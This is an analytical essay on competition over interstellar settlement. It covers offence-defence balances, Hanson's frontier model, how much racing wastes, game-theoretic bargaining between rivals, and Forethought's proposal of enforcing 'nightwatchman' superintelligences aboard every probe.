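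A partly built swarm provides power for defence, but most of its equipment is still in a few predictable places. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* suggests that an AI on Earth could wreck a giant space laser with one projectile, at a tiny fraction of what the laser cost to build. This is plausible because a laser needs a precise structure. A swarm is safer from a single hit because its collectors are separate, though fragments from one collision could cause others. Its factories and launchers are better targets, since losing them would stop the swarm from growing.

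Once both systems have working Dyson swarms, Stone thinks defence is favoured by about 5 to 1, and perhaps by as much as 20 to 1. At 5 to 1, a defender could resist another star's entire output with a fifth of its own. Stone gives several reasons for this:

- Clouds of debris around the system would absorb the first attacks and warn of others.
- The defender can react at once with nearby resources, while an attacker 100 light-years away waits a century to see whether its strike worked.
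- Repairs should cost less than attacks.
- Even a successful attacker has to occupy the system, and the defender may have ships waiting outside to return and rebuild.

The claim about repairs looks wrong for thin collectors. Melting a kilogram of iron takes about 1.25 megajoules, while Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury uses about 90 megajoules to lift and process each kilogram. Even if the collectors reflected 90% of a laser beam, destroying them would take about a seventh of the energy needed to replace them. A complete swarm also surrounds its star, so a beam aimed at it would almost certainly hit collectors.

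The delay in seeing the results of an attack is a much better argument. With eight-month doublings, a defender left with one square kilometre of collectors could rebuild a full swarm in about 37 years. An attacker more than about 18 light-years away could not see the damage and hit the system again with a beam before then. It would have to keep firing, or send ships, without knowing whether anything was left to hit. So taking over a mature system may require far more resources than wrecking it.

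Stone's ratio also applies to one system against another of the same size. An actor with 50 systems could combine their output against a single neighbour and overcome even a 20 to 1 disadvantage, then move on to the next one. Smaller actors would be safe only if they helped each other or could do enough damage in return.

Stone expects the most advanced settlements to remove large amounts of material from their stars and generate energy over a much wider area. They would then no longer depend on one star and would begin to resemble Millidge's scattered defenders. Until then, they need constant surveillance and a permanent debris field, because an undefended system could be destroyed without warning.

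*Interstellar conquests* gives a more optimistic view of the resources needed to keep out small replicators. It estimates that about 100 telescopes could watch an asteroid belt, with one more for each planet, and that a single nuclear explosion could destroy each intruder. The estimate assumes that an intruder is as easy to see as Daedalus, a 54,000-tonne starship design. Armstrong and Sandberg's 15-tonne probe has about 1/3,600 of that mass, so it could be far harder to find once its engine was off.

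The essay's example of a secret launch shows why early defences matter. If a follower took Wolf 359, about eight light-years away, while the leader took the other nearby stars, the follower could use it as a base for reaching more distant ones. The leader would have perhaps two decades after the landing to remove the follower easily. News of the landing would take eight years to reach Earth, and an attack at 90% of light speed would take almost nine more, leaving the leader about three years to decide.

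Nobody has measured any of these ratios. A commenter on Joe Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025) put the chance that space combat favours defence at about 80%. The commenter's main worry was that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets because they cannot move fast enough. If so, an actor would have to choose between using its resources efficiently and keeping them safe.

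### The military case for attack

Writers on present-day space warfare tend to expect attackers to have the advantage. *In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) argues that defenders in space largely lose the advantages traditionally thought to make defence the stronger form of war on land. A defending army on land is close to its supplies and can hide or fortify its position, while an advancing one eventually runs out of strength. In space, according to Kleitz, everything is visible and supply bases are remote, so defence means an immediate counterattack, or "parallel offensive".

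Goodman's *Offensive Dominance in Space* reaches a similar conclusion about the US Space Force. Better weapons, more mobile spacecraft and better tracking of objects in orbit help attackers and make conflict more likely. Goodman thinks the Space Force could offset this by prioritizing defensive technology and tactics and sharing more information.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. A satellite in Earth orbit is fragile, follows a predictable path and gets its replacement parts from the ground, so its owner is usually no closer to it than an attacker is. A mature settlement around another star has its own factories, and its attacker is light-years away. The military argument therefore applies best to a ramp-up in the solar system and to newly arrived settlements, where Stone also expects attackers to have the advantage.

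That timing is destabilizing because a leader's industry is easiest to attack when its rivals have most to gain from stopping it. Kleitz accepts that an advantage for attackers makes striking first more tempting, though deterrence and arms control could reduce the danger.

### Whether settlers would live in fear of attack

The philosopher Émile Torres argued in Nautilus in 2018 that spreading through space could make humanity's destruction more likely. Settlers would evolve, alter their bodies and minds, and develop different cultures until they could no longer understand or trust each other. Each group's defences would then look like preparations for an attack, so its neighbours would arm themselves too. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even if everyone wants peace.

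On Earth, states reduce this fear by enforcing laws. Torres thinks no government could do so between the stars, because help would arrive far too late. A ship travelling at a quarter of light speed would take about 80 years to reach Gliese 581, some 20 light-years away. Torres doesn't expect deterrence to work either. With billions of groups, a victim might not know whom to strike back at, and a group might attack a harmless neighbour because the neighbour could become dangerous later. *Colder Wars*, by the writer Gwern, similarly holds that mutual deterrence will fail in outer space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost guaranteed.

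In reply, Ćirković argues that defenders would have an overwhelming advantage in information, supplies and the ability to concentrate their forces. Only a huge technological gap could overcome it, and he thinks such a gap is highly unlikely between groups descended from humans. A group looking for resources would do better to take one of the galaxy's billions of undefended stars, and broadcasting an ideology would take far fewer resources than fighting to spread it. He also doubts that aggression would survive once intelligent beings no longer evolved by natural selection.

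Ćirković is especially dismissive of weapons that could destroy a galaxy, which Torres had raised in an academic version of the argument. Pulling the Milky Way's stars away from one another would take tens of millions of years and about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, as much as converting more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy would release. But a war could ruin a galaxy's settlements without moving its stars, for example with Millidge's beams, so this objection answers only the most extreme version of Torres's fear.

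His point about undefended stars holds only for a limited time. If rival actors launch probes at every star in the galaxy, few stars will remain unclaimed after about 100,000 years. Ćirković replies that resources in other galaxies would still be easier to take than defended ones. That is probably true for an actor with time to travel, but it doesn't help one that fears its neighbour. Large gaps in strength also seem more likely than he suggests if the actors have gone through a fast ramp-up.

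Korhonen offers the best reason to expect restraint. An attacker that wants to avoid retaliation has to identify every important target, hit them all hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to respond, and have no third party willing to punish it. If each condition holds with a probability of 95%, the chance of being struck back is

1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%

If the attacker is 90% sure of each condition, the risk of failure rises to 34%. To get it below 1%, an attacker would have to be about 99.75% sure of every condition. This assumes the conditions are independent, and the risk would be lower if meeting one made the others more likely to be met. Even so, few attackers could be that confident about a target they see as it was decades or centuries ago.

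Survivors add to the danger for an attacker because they could rebuild. Korhonen says that 5,000 people, growing by 1% a year, could repopulate Earth to seven billion in a little over 700 years. At that rate it would take about 1,400 years, but self-replicating industry could recover within decades. The most likely third parties are colonies related to the attacker or the victim, since they would be in contact with the victim and could reasonably fear being attacked next.

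Torres's worry about identifying the attacker also seems weaker early in settlement. A beam arrives from the direction of its source, and if only two or three actors have left the solar system, the victim has few suspects. Projectiles that change course and weapons hidden far from their owner's home would be harder to trace. The problem would get worse as settlements multiplied and became independent.

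Deterrence also works only if the victim can still strike back. A mature settlement can hide weapons and backup factories far from its star, but a new one has nothing to retaliate with. Its best protection is its parent's promise to respond, possibly centuries later. That promise is much more believable if the founders have already built it into the machines that run each settlement, along with any rules against attacking others.

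## What racing costs, and whether rivals would agree instead

A race uses up resources that the winners could have kept. If it uses up only a little, rivals have little to gain from an agreement, but if it uses up most of the resources at stake, they would do far better to divide them peacefully. Estimates of the waste range from almost nothing to nearly everything, depending mainly on how often settlers stop and launch again along the way.

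### Hanson's model of the frontier

The high estimates go back to Hanson's 1998 model, in which nobody enforces property rights and whoever lands first at an "oasis", such as a star, keeps it. A colony grows there for s years and then launches N probes, which fly a distance x at speed v. The number it can launch is

N = (R − F)/C

where R is the colony's resources after s years, F is the fixed cost of a launch site and C is the cost of each probe. Collisions and breakdowns destroy most of the probes, so only one in A arrives, and each colony founds N/A new ones. A generation lasts T = s + δ + x/v years, where δ is the time a probe needs to stop and start building. The frontier advances at an average speed of x/T.

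Suppose a colony can launch 1,024 probes 40 years after the probe that founded it arrives, the probes travel at 90% of light speed, and accidents destroy half of the remaining probes every ten light-years. The table shows the results for targets at different distances.

| Length of each hop | New colonies per colony | Average speed of the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years | 512 | 20% of c |
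| 50 light-years | 32 | 52% of c |
| 100 light-years | 1 | 66% of c |

Colonists who make short hops multiply quickly but spend most of their time building, so others soon take the stars ahead of them. Hanson shows that this holds generally. If each frontier colony founds more than one successor, some colonies can give up part of that growth to move faster, and their descendants pull ahead. The process stops only when, on average, just one of the probes a colony launches survives (N = A).

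Selection also favours spending more resources on tougher probes. If the risk per light-year is constant, making each probe twice as hard to destroy reduces the number needed to its square root. A colony that would otherwise need a trillion probes would need only a million, so it would be willing to spend up to a million times as many resources on each one.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire in the "cosmic commons". Settlers at the frontier use whatever supports rapid growth and move on, and those who fall behind try to catch up instead of building anything lasting. But the fire leaves the "slow-burning trunks" mostly untouched, which could include most starlight and most of the matter in stars if collecting them takes too long to be worthwhile in a race. A slower wave of settlers could use what the first one left, and Hanson says the lack of such later waves is perhaps the model's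 most serious omission. His prediction of heavy waste is therefore much stronger for resources that support rapid growth than for a star system's resources as a whole.

Hanson's 2008 book chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, retells the model in plain language. He gives at least a 5% chance that its assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now. One of those assumptions is that no probe can reliably cross a million light-years in a single voyage. Fast settlers then have to stop often, which creates the many generations that selection needs.

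### Why patient settlers could keep up

At such a frontier, a civilisation that wants to fill the universe with good lives could race as hard as one that values expansion for its own sake, then turn to its real goals once there is nothing left to claim. Its probes would only have to carry some extra instructions. If these slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, it would reach a target ten billion light-years away less than four days after an otherwise identical rival.

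The finite size of the reachable universe also limits what a pure expander can gain from being slightly faster. If the two sides start ten light-years apart and the patient side is slower by a trillionth, the expander must travel about ten trillion light-years to get round it and take the territory behind it, which is about 650 times the distance to the reachability horizon. But a speed penalty of one part in a billion would lose the patient side some of the most distant galaxies.

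Another reason selection may be weaker than in biology is that machines can compare copies of their instructions and correct errors. A probe's distant descendants could therefore still have their founders' goals.

By this argument, the patient side keeps its share of the territory, but the territory may no longer be worth having, since the patient side has to burn resources as fast as its rival for as long as the race lasts. However, nobody has a reason to burn the last stars reached, because there is nowhere left to send a probe. Half of the volume of a sphere is in the outermost fifth of its radius, so even settlers who burned everything closer to home would keep half of the resources.

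The patient side must also be able to stop devoting resources to competition when the race ends. If every system needs a growing arsenal to protect it from neighbours, those resources may never go towards good lives. The strategy therefore depends on defence needing few resources, and on founders writing the right instructions before the first launch.

### How much a race can burn

Sandberg expects much less waste than Hanson because Sandberg's probes travel much further between stops. On his assumption of perfect conversion, one solar system could send 5,400 tonnes of equipment at γ = 3.7 to every star in the reachable universe.

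Actors in a first launch can use up only the resources they already own. If two rivals used up the entire solar system in a race for the Milky Way's ten billion target stars, they would have spent the equivalent of one ten-billionth of those stars' resources. Using up 1% would take 100 million star systems, so settlers could do it only by launching repeatedly from systems they had captured. The waste Hanson describes therefore requires many short hops, whereas Sandberg's model has few.

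Sandberg allows two exceptions. On a very dangerous route, an actor may need to send an enormous number of probes for one to survive. And once rivals have reached the same maximum speed, each may keep sending extra probes for more chances to win.

The lottery can be very wasteful. Suppose an actor spends a on tickets, its rival spends b, and the prize is worth V. The actor's expected gain is

V × a/(a + b) − a

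If both rivals choose their best response, each spends V/4, so together they spend half the prize's value on the contest. With n equal rivals, the fraction is (n − 1)/n, or 90% for ten. But rivals can't spend more than they have, so two actors who own one star system between them can't waste half a galaxy's worth of resources. The risk of waste is greater later, when several actors have large territories and compete for the remainder.

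Probes might also burn resources without stopping, by sweeping up matter as they fly. Bringing stationary matter up to a probe's speed takes so much energy that, even with perfect conversion of matter to energy, a probe at 99% of light speed could keep only about 7% of what it collected and would have to throw the rest backwards as radiation. Going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed shortens a journey by less than 1%, so a detour to collect fuel would lose more time than the extra speed saved if it made the route even 1% longer.

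The largest loss Sandberg mentions comes from using resources too early. He cites work with Armstrong and Ćirković suggesting that resources could be worth up to 10³⁰ times as much in the far future, when a colder universe makes computing more efficient. If that is right, a conflict that forced actors to use up their stores now could waste far more than any launch. Sandberg therefore rejects the idea that settlement is harmless enough to happen "in any form", although he expects the race itself to use few resources.

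### When racing pays

The game between rivals depends on how much racing wastes. Suppose two equal actors, A and B, compete for resources worth 100. If both hold back, they split the resources equally. If only one races, it takes everything, and if both race, they again take equal shares. Whether one or both race, racing wastes the same fraction of what the racers take. The tables list A's payoff first.

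With 1% burned:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 50, 50 | 0, 99 |
| A races | 99, 0 | 49.5, 49.5 |

Racing is the dominant choice here, which means each actor does better by racing whatever the other does. If B holds back, A gets 99 by racing instead of 50, and if B races, A gets 49.5 instead of nothing. An agreement that both could trust would give each actor only 0.5 more than if both raced, while an actor that broke it as the other complied would gain 49.

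With 90% burned:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 50, 50 | 0, 10 |
| A races | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

Racing is no longer the best choice regardless of what the rival does. If B holds back, A does best by holding back too, and an agreement to do so is worth 45 to each side. But if A expects B to race, A should race as well, because racing then yields 5 and holding back yields nothing. Both outcomes are stable, and the actors will reach the better one only if each trusts the other to hold back.

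Rivals need little trust to hold back if racing would burn nearly all of the resources. If racing burns a fraction w, an actor should hold back when it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than (1 − w)/w. That threshold is about 11% when racing burns 90% of the resources and about 67% when it burns 60%. If racing burns less than 50%, no amount of trust makes holding back worthwhile.

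The second table may be too optimistic, because in it an actor racing alone burns as much as two racing each other. An actor whose rival stays at home could expand more slowly and burn perhaps 1%. It would then get 99, while a race between the two would still leave each with 5. Racing dominates again, even though an agreement is worth 45 to each side. This seems the most realistic form of the high-waste case, since Hanson's settlers spend so much on speed only because others do the same.

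Unequal shares make agreements harder to keep. An actor promised a share s of the total has no reason to race alone if doing so would burn more than 1 − s of it. That threshold is 20% for an actor promised 80%, but an actor promised 20% would be tempted to race unless doing so burned more than 80%. The weaker party would therefore need closer watching than the stronger one if it could start first.

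Even a 1% loss from racing would be large to someone who cares about the total. If ten billion galaxies are reachable, 1% is 100 million of them. Waiting while rivals negotiated would put only about two galaxies a year out of reach, so for someone who values every galaxy equally, avoiding that loss would justify about 50 million years of delay. A selfish actor worried about losing its half would find this argument weak.

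### Why rivals might fail to agree

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided. Some division should always leave both sides better off than fighting, but rational rivals might still fail to agree on one for three reasons. They may have private information that they gain from hiding or exaggerating, they may be unable to commit to a deal, or the prize may be impossible to divide. All three reasons can also apply to a race for resources in space.

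#### Private information

Suppose racing uses up a fraction w of the resources. An actor that expects to win a share p of what remains will accept any deal that gives it at least p(1 − w) of the original total. Two actors can therefore agree only if their expected shares add up to no more than 1/(1 − w). If racing uses up 1%, the limit is about 101%, so they can't agree if each expects to win 51%. If racing uses up half or more, they can agree even when each is certain it would win everything that remains.

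When racing wastes little, small disagreements about relative strength are enough to prevent a deal, and the uncertainties are large. A follower seven months behind could get a third of the Sun's light or almost none, depending on how fast industry doubles, and two governments could easily disagree about how fast that will be.

An actor may also be unable to prove how good its plan is without making the plan useless. The weaker actor in the Colonel Blotto game, for example, expects a share only because its rival doesn't know its targets. Inspectors could avoid this problem by counting energy supplies and probes while leaving the destinations secret, since the expected shares depend on the ratio of resources. But they would find it much harder to measure a secret advantage in AI or engine design.

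#### Commitment

For two actors in the same solar system, the greatest obstacle to an agreement is probably that neither can commit to keeping it. Suppose either could take 99% of the resources by launching first. Each would then wait only if it expected to get at least 99% by waiting, and no division can give both that much. Both may prefer an equal split and still launch, because each fears that the other is about to.

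A launch is also hard to reverse. If a probe travels at 80% of light speed, a recall signal sent a year after launch would catch it four light-years away. At 99%, the signal would catch it 99 light-years away. If the target is closer than that, the probe reaches it before the signal catches up. A recall would also require the owner to choose to send the signal and the probe to obey it.

Over longer distances, punishment comes too late to deter some violations. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes a hypothetical aggressor that conquers an occupied galaxy. Neighbours might learn of the conquest only after millions of years, and each might prefer to strengthen its own defences and leave the punishment to others.

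Long delays do less damage to continuing exchanges than Forethought suggests. In its example, someone on Earth and someone in Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away, each use some resources as the other would like. Suppose each gives up one unit a year to provide something worth two units to the other. A cheat gains five million units before the other side finds out and stops. An honest partner gains a net one unit a year, and does better if the trade would otherwise last more than five million years. Since stars last for billions of years, a patient actor has good reason to be honest. The harder problem is that the partner may never find out about cheating because, as Forethought points out, a computer doing what was promised may look the same from space as one doing something else.

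Shifts in power create another commitment problem. A country that expects to be much stronger in five years cannot easily promise that it won't demand better terms then, so its rival may prefer to act while it still can. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026) discusses this kind of situation between the United States and China, including whether the United States could use its lead in rockets to lock rivals out of space. Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, expects the United States to build that capability but not to use it. The capability could still affect the terms of a wider bargain between the two countries.

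Hanson's 2008 chapter suggests that a deal is easiest to enforce early, while industry and technology near Earth are still improving quickly, because anyone who breaks away can expect richer and more advanced pursuers. Once that growth slows, threats and rewards from home can no longer reach the fastest settlers. Early in that growth, however, the parties also know least about what they are dividing.

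#### Prizes that cannot be divided

Ten billion galaxies are a highly divisible prize. Even when a prize can't be divided, states can usually compensate each other in some other way, so Fearon doubted that indivisibility explained many wars. Division may be even easier between actors who want different things. For example, one that wants resources for use at home could take nearby stars, while one that cares about the total amount of happiness could take distant galaxies.

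Rivals would find it harder to agree about the Sun and Earth, or when their values conflict. Two swarms of solar collectors can share the Sun's light by agreement, but whoever holds the innermost orbits could shade the other at any time. Rivals can't split military control of Earth, because neither would then control it. An actor that wants to prevent something everywhere, such as the creation of suffering minds, can't easily compromise either, because even if it got 99% of the galaxies, others could still create such minds in the remaining 1%.

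### Whether competition leaves room for choice

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* is about when competition would push the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, as Assadi thinks happened with the spread of agriculture. Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent this: a world government, strong coordination between several powers, and a strong advantage for defenders.

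The last of these, easy defence, works poorly for unclaimed resources. It lets actors live as they like in territory they already have, without constantly matching their neighbours, so it would protect variety once the stars had owners. But it also makes the first arrival's claim permanent, which raises the reward for racing and would intensify the competition to claim stars. Preventing the race therefore takes a government or an agreement, and an agreement has to be reached before the launches.

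### An enforcer on every probe

Forethought's plan, published in August 2026, is meant to solve the commitment problem by sending an enforcer with the settlers. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry an artificial superintelligence called a nightwatchman, after the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state limited to protecting people and property and enforcing contracts.

The idea of nightwatchmen comes from a supplement on space governance to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The supplement suggests using them to stop colonies from seizing resources that belong to others. Forethought extends their job to three dangers: wasteful racing, weapons or experiments that could destroy whole regions of space, and suffering on an astronomical scale. Forethought admits that nobody knows how serious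 the waste from racing would be.

The case for enforcement everywhere rests on numbers. If each of ten billion star systems has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10¹⁰) ≈ 99.995%

This assumes that the risks are independent. A disaster matters to everyone only if it can spread. The worst case Forethought mentions is a bubble of altered vacuum expanding at the speed of light, and physicists don't know whether one can be triggered.

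The nightwatchman would keep a decisive strategic advantage within its own star system. It would monitor large industry and new superintelligences there, and stop any probe from leaving without a copy of the nightwatchman on board. It could limit launch speeds so that settlers didn't burn resources racing each other. Two parties in different systems could ask their nightwatchmen to enforce a contract, which would solve the problem of the trade with Andromeda. In all other matters, settlers would govern themselves.

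Forethought raises serious objections to its own plan. A bad set of rules could last forever. Rules that were too broad or too hard to change would block moral progress, and someone would find a way round rules that were too narrow or too easy to change. Forethought wants a long period of reflection before anyone finalizes the rules, even if this delays the launches.

Identical nightwatchmen would also share any flaw. Since each one can overpower everyone in its system, a single bug could threaten every colony at once. Different designs would avoid this but increase the chance that at least one is faulty. With 100 independent designs, each with a 1% chance of a serious flaw, that chance is about 63%. If a single rogue system can destroy all the others, using different designs would be more dangerous than using one.

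A nightwatchman might also have to watch every large industrial site in its system, which many people would regard as a loss of freedom or privacy whatever it prevented. Forethought wouldn't trust any present government with such power, and would probably oppose its own plan if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow rules. To limit the harm, the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of space has separated the galaxies, but they could then do nothing to prevent suffering.

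Changing the rules would be harder than the plan implies. Forethought suggests that everyone could vote on a new prohibition and every nightwatchman would adopt it. But signals from most of a fast-growing territory can never reach Earth, as Olson calculated, so most people's votes could never be counted there. A workable system would have to let regions decide separately, and their rules would diverge.

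The plan is also weakest at the start. Nightwatchmen can control launches from colonies, but someone else has to ensure that the first probes from the solar system carry them. A small probe takes little energy to launch, and one that left without a nightwatchman could found colonies with no limit on racing. Rivals on Earth would still need to reach an agreement and inspect each other's launches. Nightwatchmen could then enforce that agreement after the probes have left.

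### Dividing the claims in advance

The supplement to *AI 2040* also considers who should own resources in space. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a critical post on LessWrong, describes some of its ideas. People would receive claims to these resources, which they could sell, perhaps after a waiting period. They might receive the claims in stages, with 10% handed out now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. The scenario's epilogue also includes a plan to give 10% of resources to people who behaved altruistically.

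The supplement warns that people who expect resources to be divided by bargaining power will spend the intelligence explosion "jockeying for position" instead of working together to reduce risks. The post's author thinks the epilogue creates the same incentive, because the rich could buy up other people's galaxies, so that wealth at the time of the transition would decide who owned the universe. The author compares this with Russia in the 1990s, where ordinary citizens received shares in state companies and sold them cheaply, and a few people gained control.

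The post proposes either banning the sale of claims or dividing space in stages, starting with everything within 1,000 light-years and moving outward one 1,000-light-year shell at a time. Staged division would leave almost all of the reachable volume undivided at first, since the first stage covers less than a billion-billionth of it. It would also lower the stakes of the first negotiation. A commenter pointed out that people could gain larger shares in later rounds by copying themselves. The author replied that the rules could count copies as one person.

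Staged division relies on a promise to hold later rounds, and an actor that becomes strong enough after the first may refuse to hold the second. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* favours delaying decisions about space and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary, which leaves more choices for later but gives today's weaker parties less to rely on. A temporary ban on interstellar launches might combine the two approaches. It would be simple to state, would sacrifice very few galaxies, and would give the parties time to negotiate. But they would need to enforce it on each other throughout, which gets harder as their industries spread through the solar system.

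### Whether today's claims would survive

All plans to distribute galaxies assume that someone will honour the claims. *On owning galaxies* rejects the belief that shares in an AI company will one day buy moons and galaxies. It says that people who expect property rights to survive a transformation on that scale show "a huge lack of imagination for the future".

A commenter on *On owning galaxies* argues that the survival of existing property rights is one of many possible scenarios. If AI is misaligned, nobody gets anything. If it is aligned with the good of humanity as a whole, it might redistribute all wealth. But if companies build AI that follows the specification they wrote for it, it could leave existing property rights in place. The commenter considers this a strong possibility because it is closest to how developers align their systems today.

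The sceptics are right that a legal title has little force against an actor that can ignore the courts. Government declarations have the same weakness. Dinner (2026), in *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation*, reports that President Trump asserted America's right to develop and settle the solar system under US law. China has no more reason to respect that assertion than the United States would have to respect a similar one from China.

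An agreement between rivals is less fragile, because it can rest on each side's power to harm the other. As long as several actors can still block each other's launches or start a race that all of them would regret, each has a reason to honour the others' shares. A claim is most doubtful when its owner has no such power, as is true of nearly everyone who would receive a galaxy under these plans.
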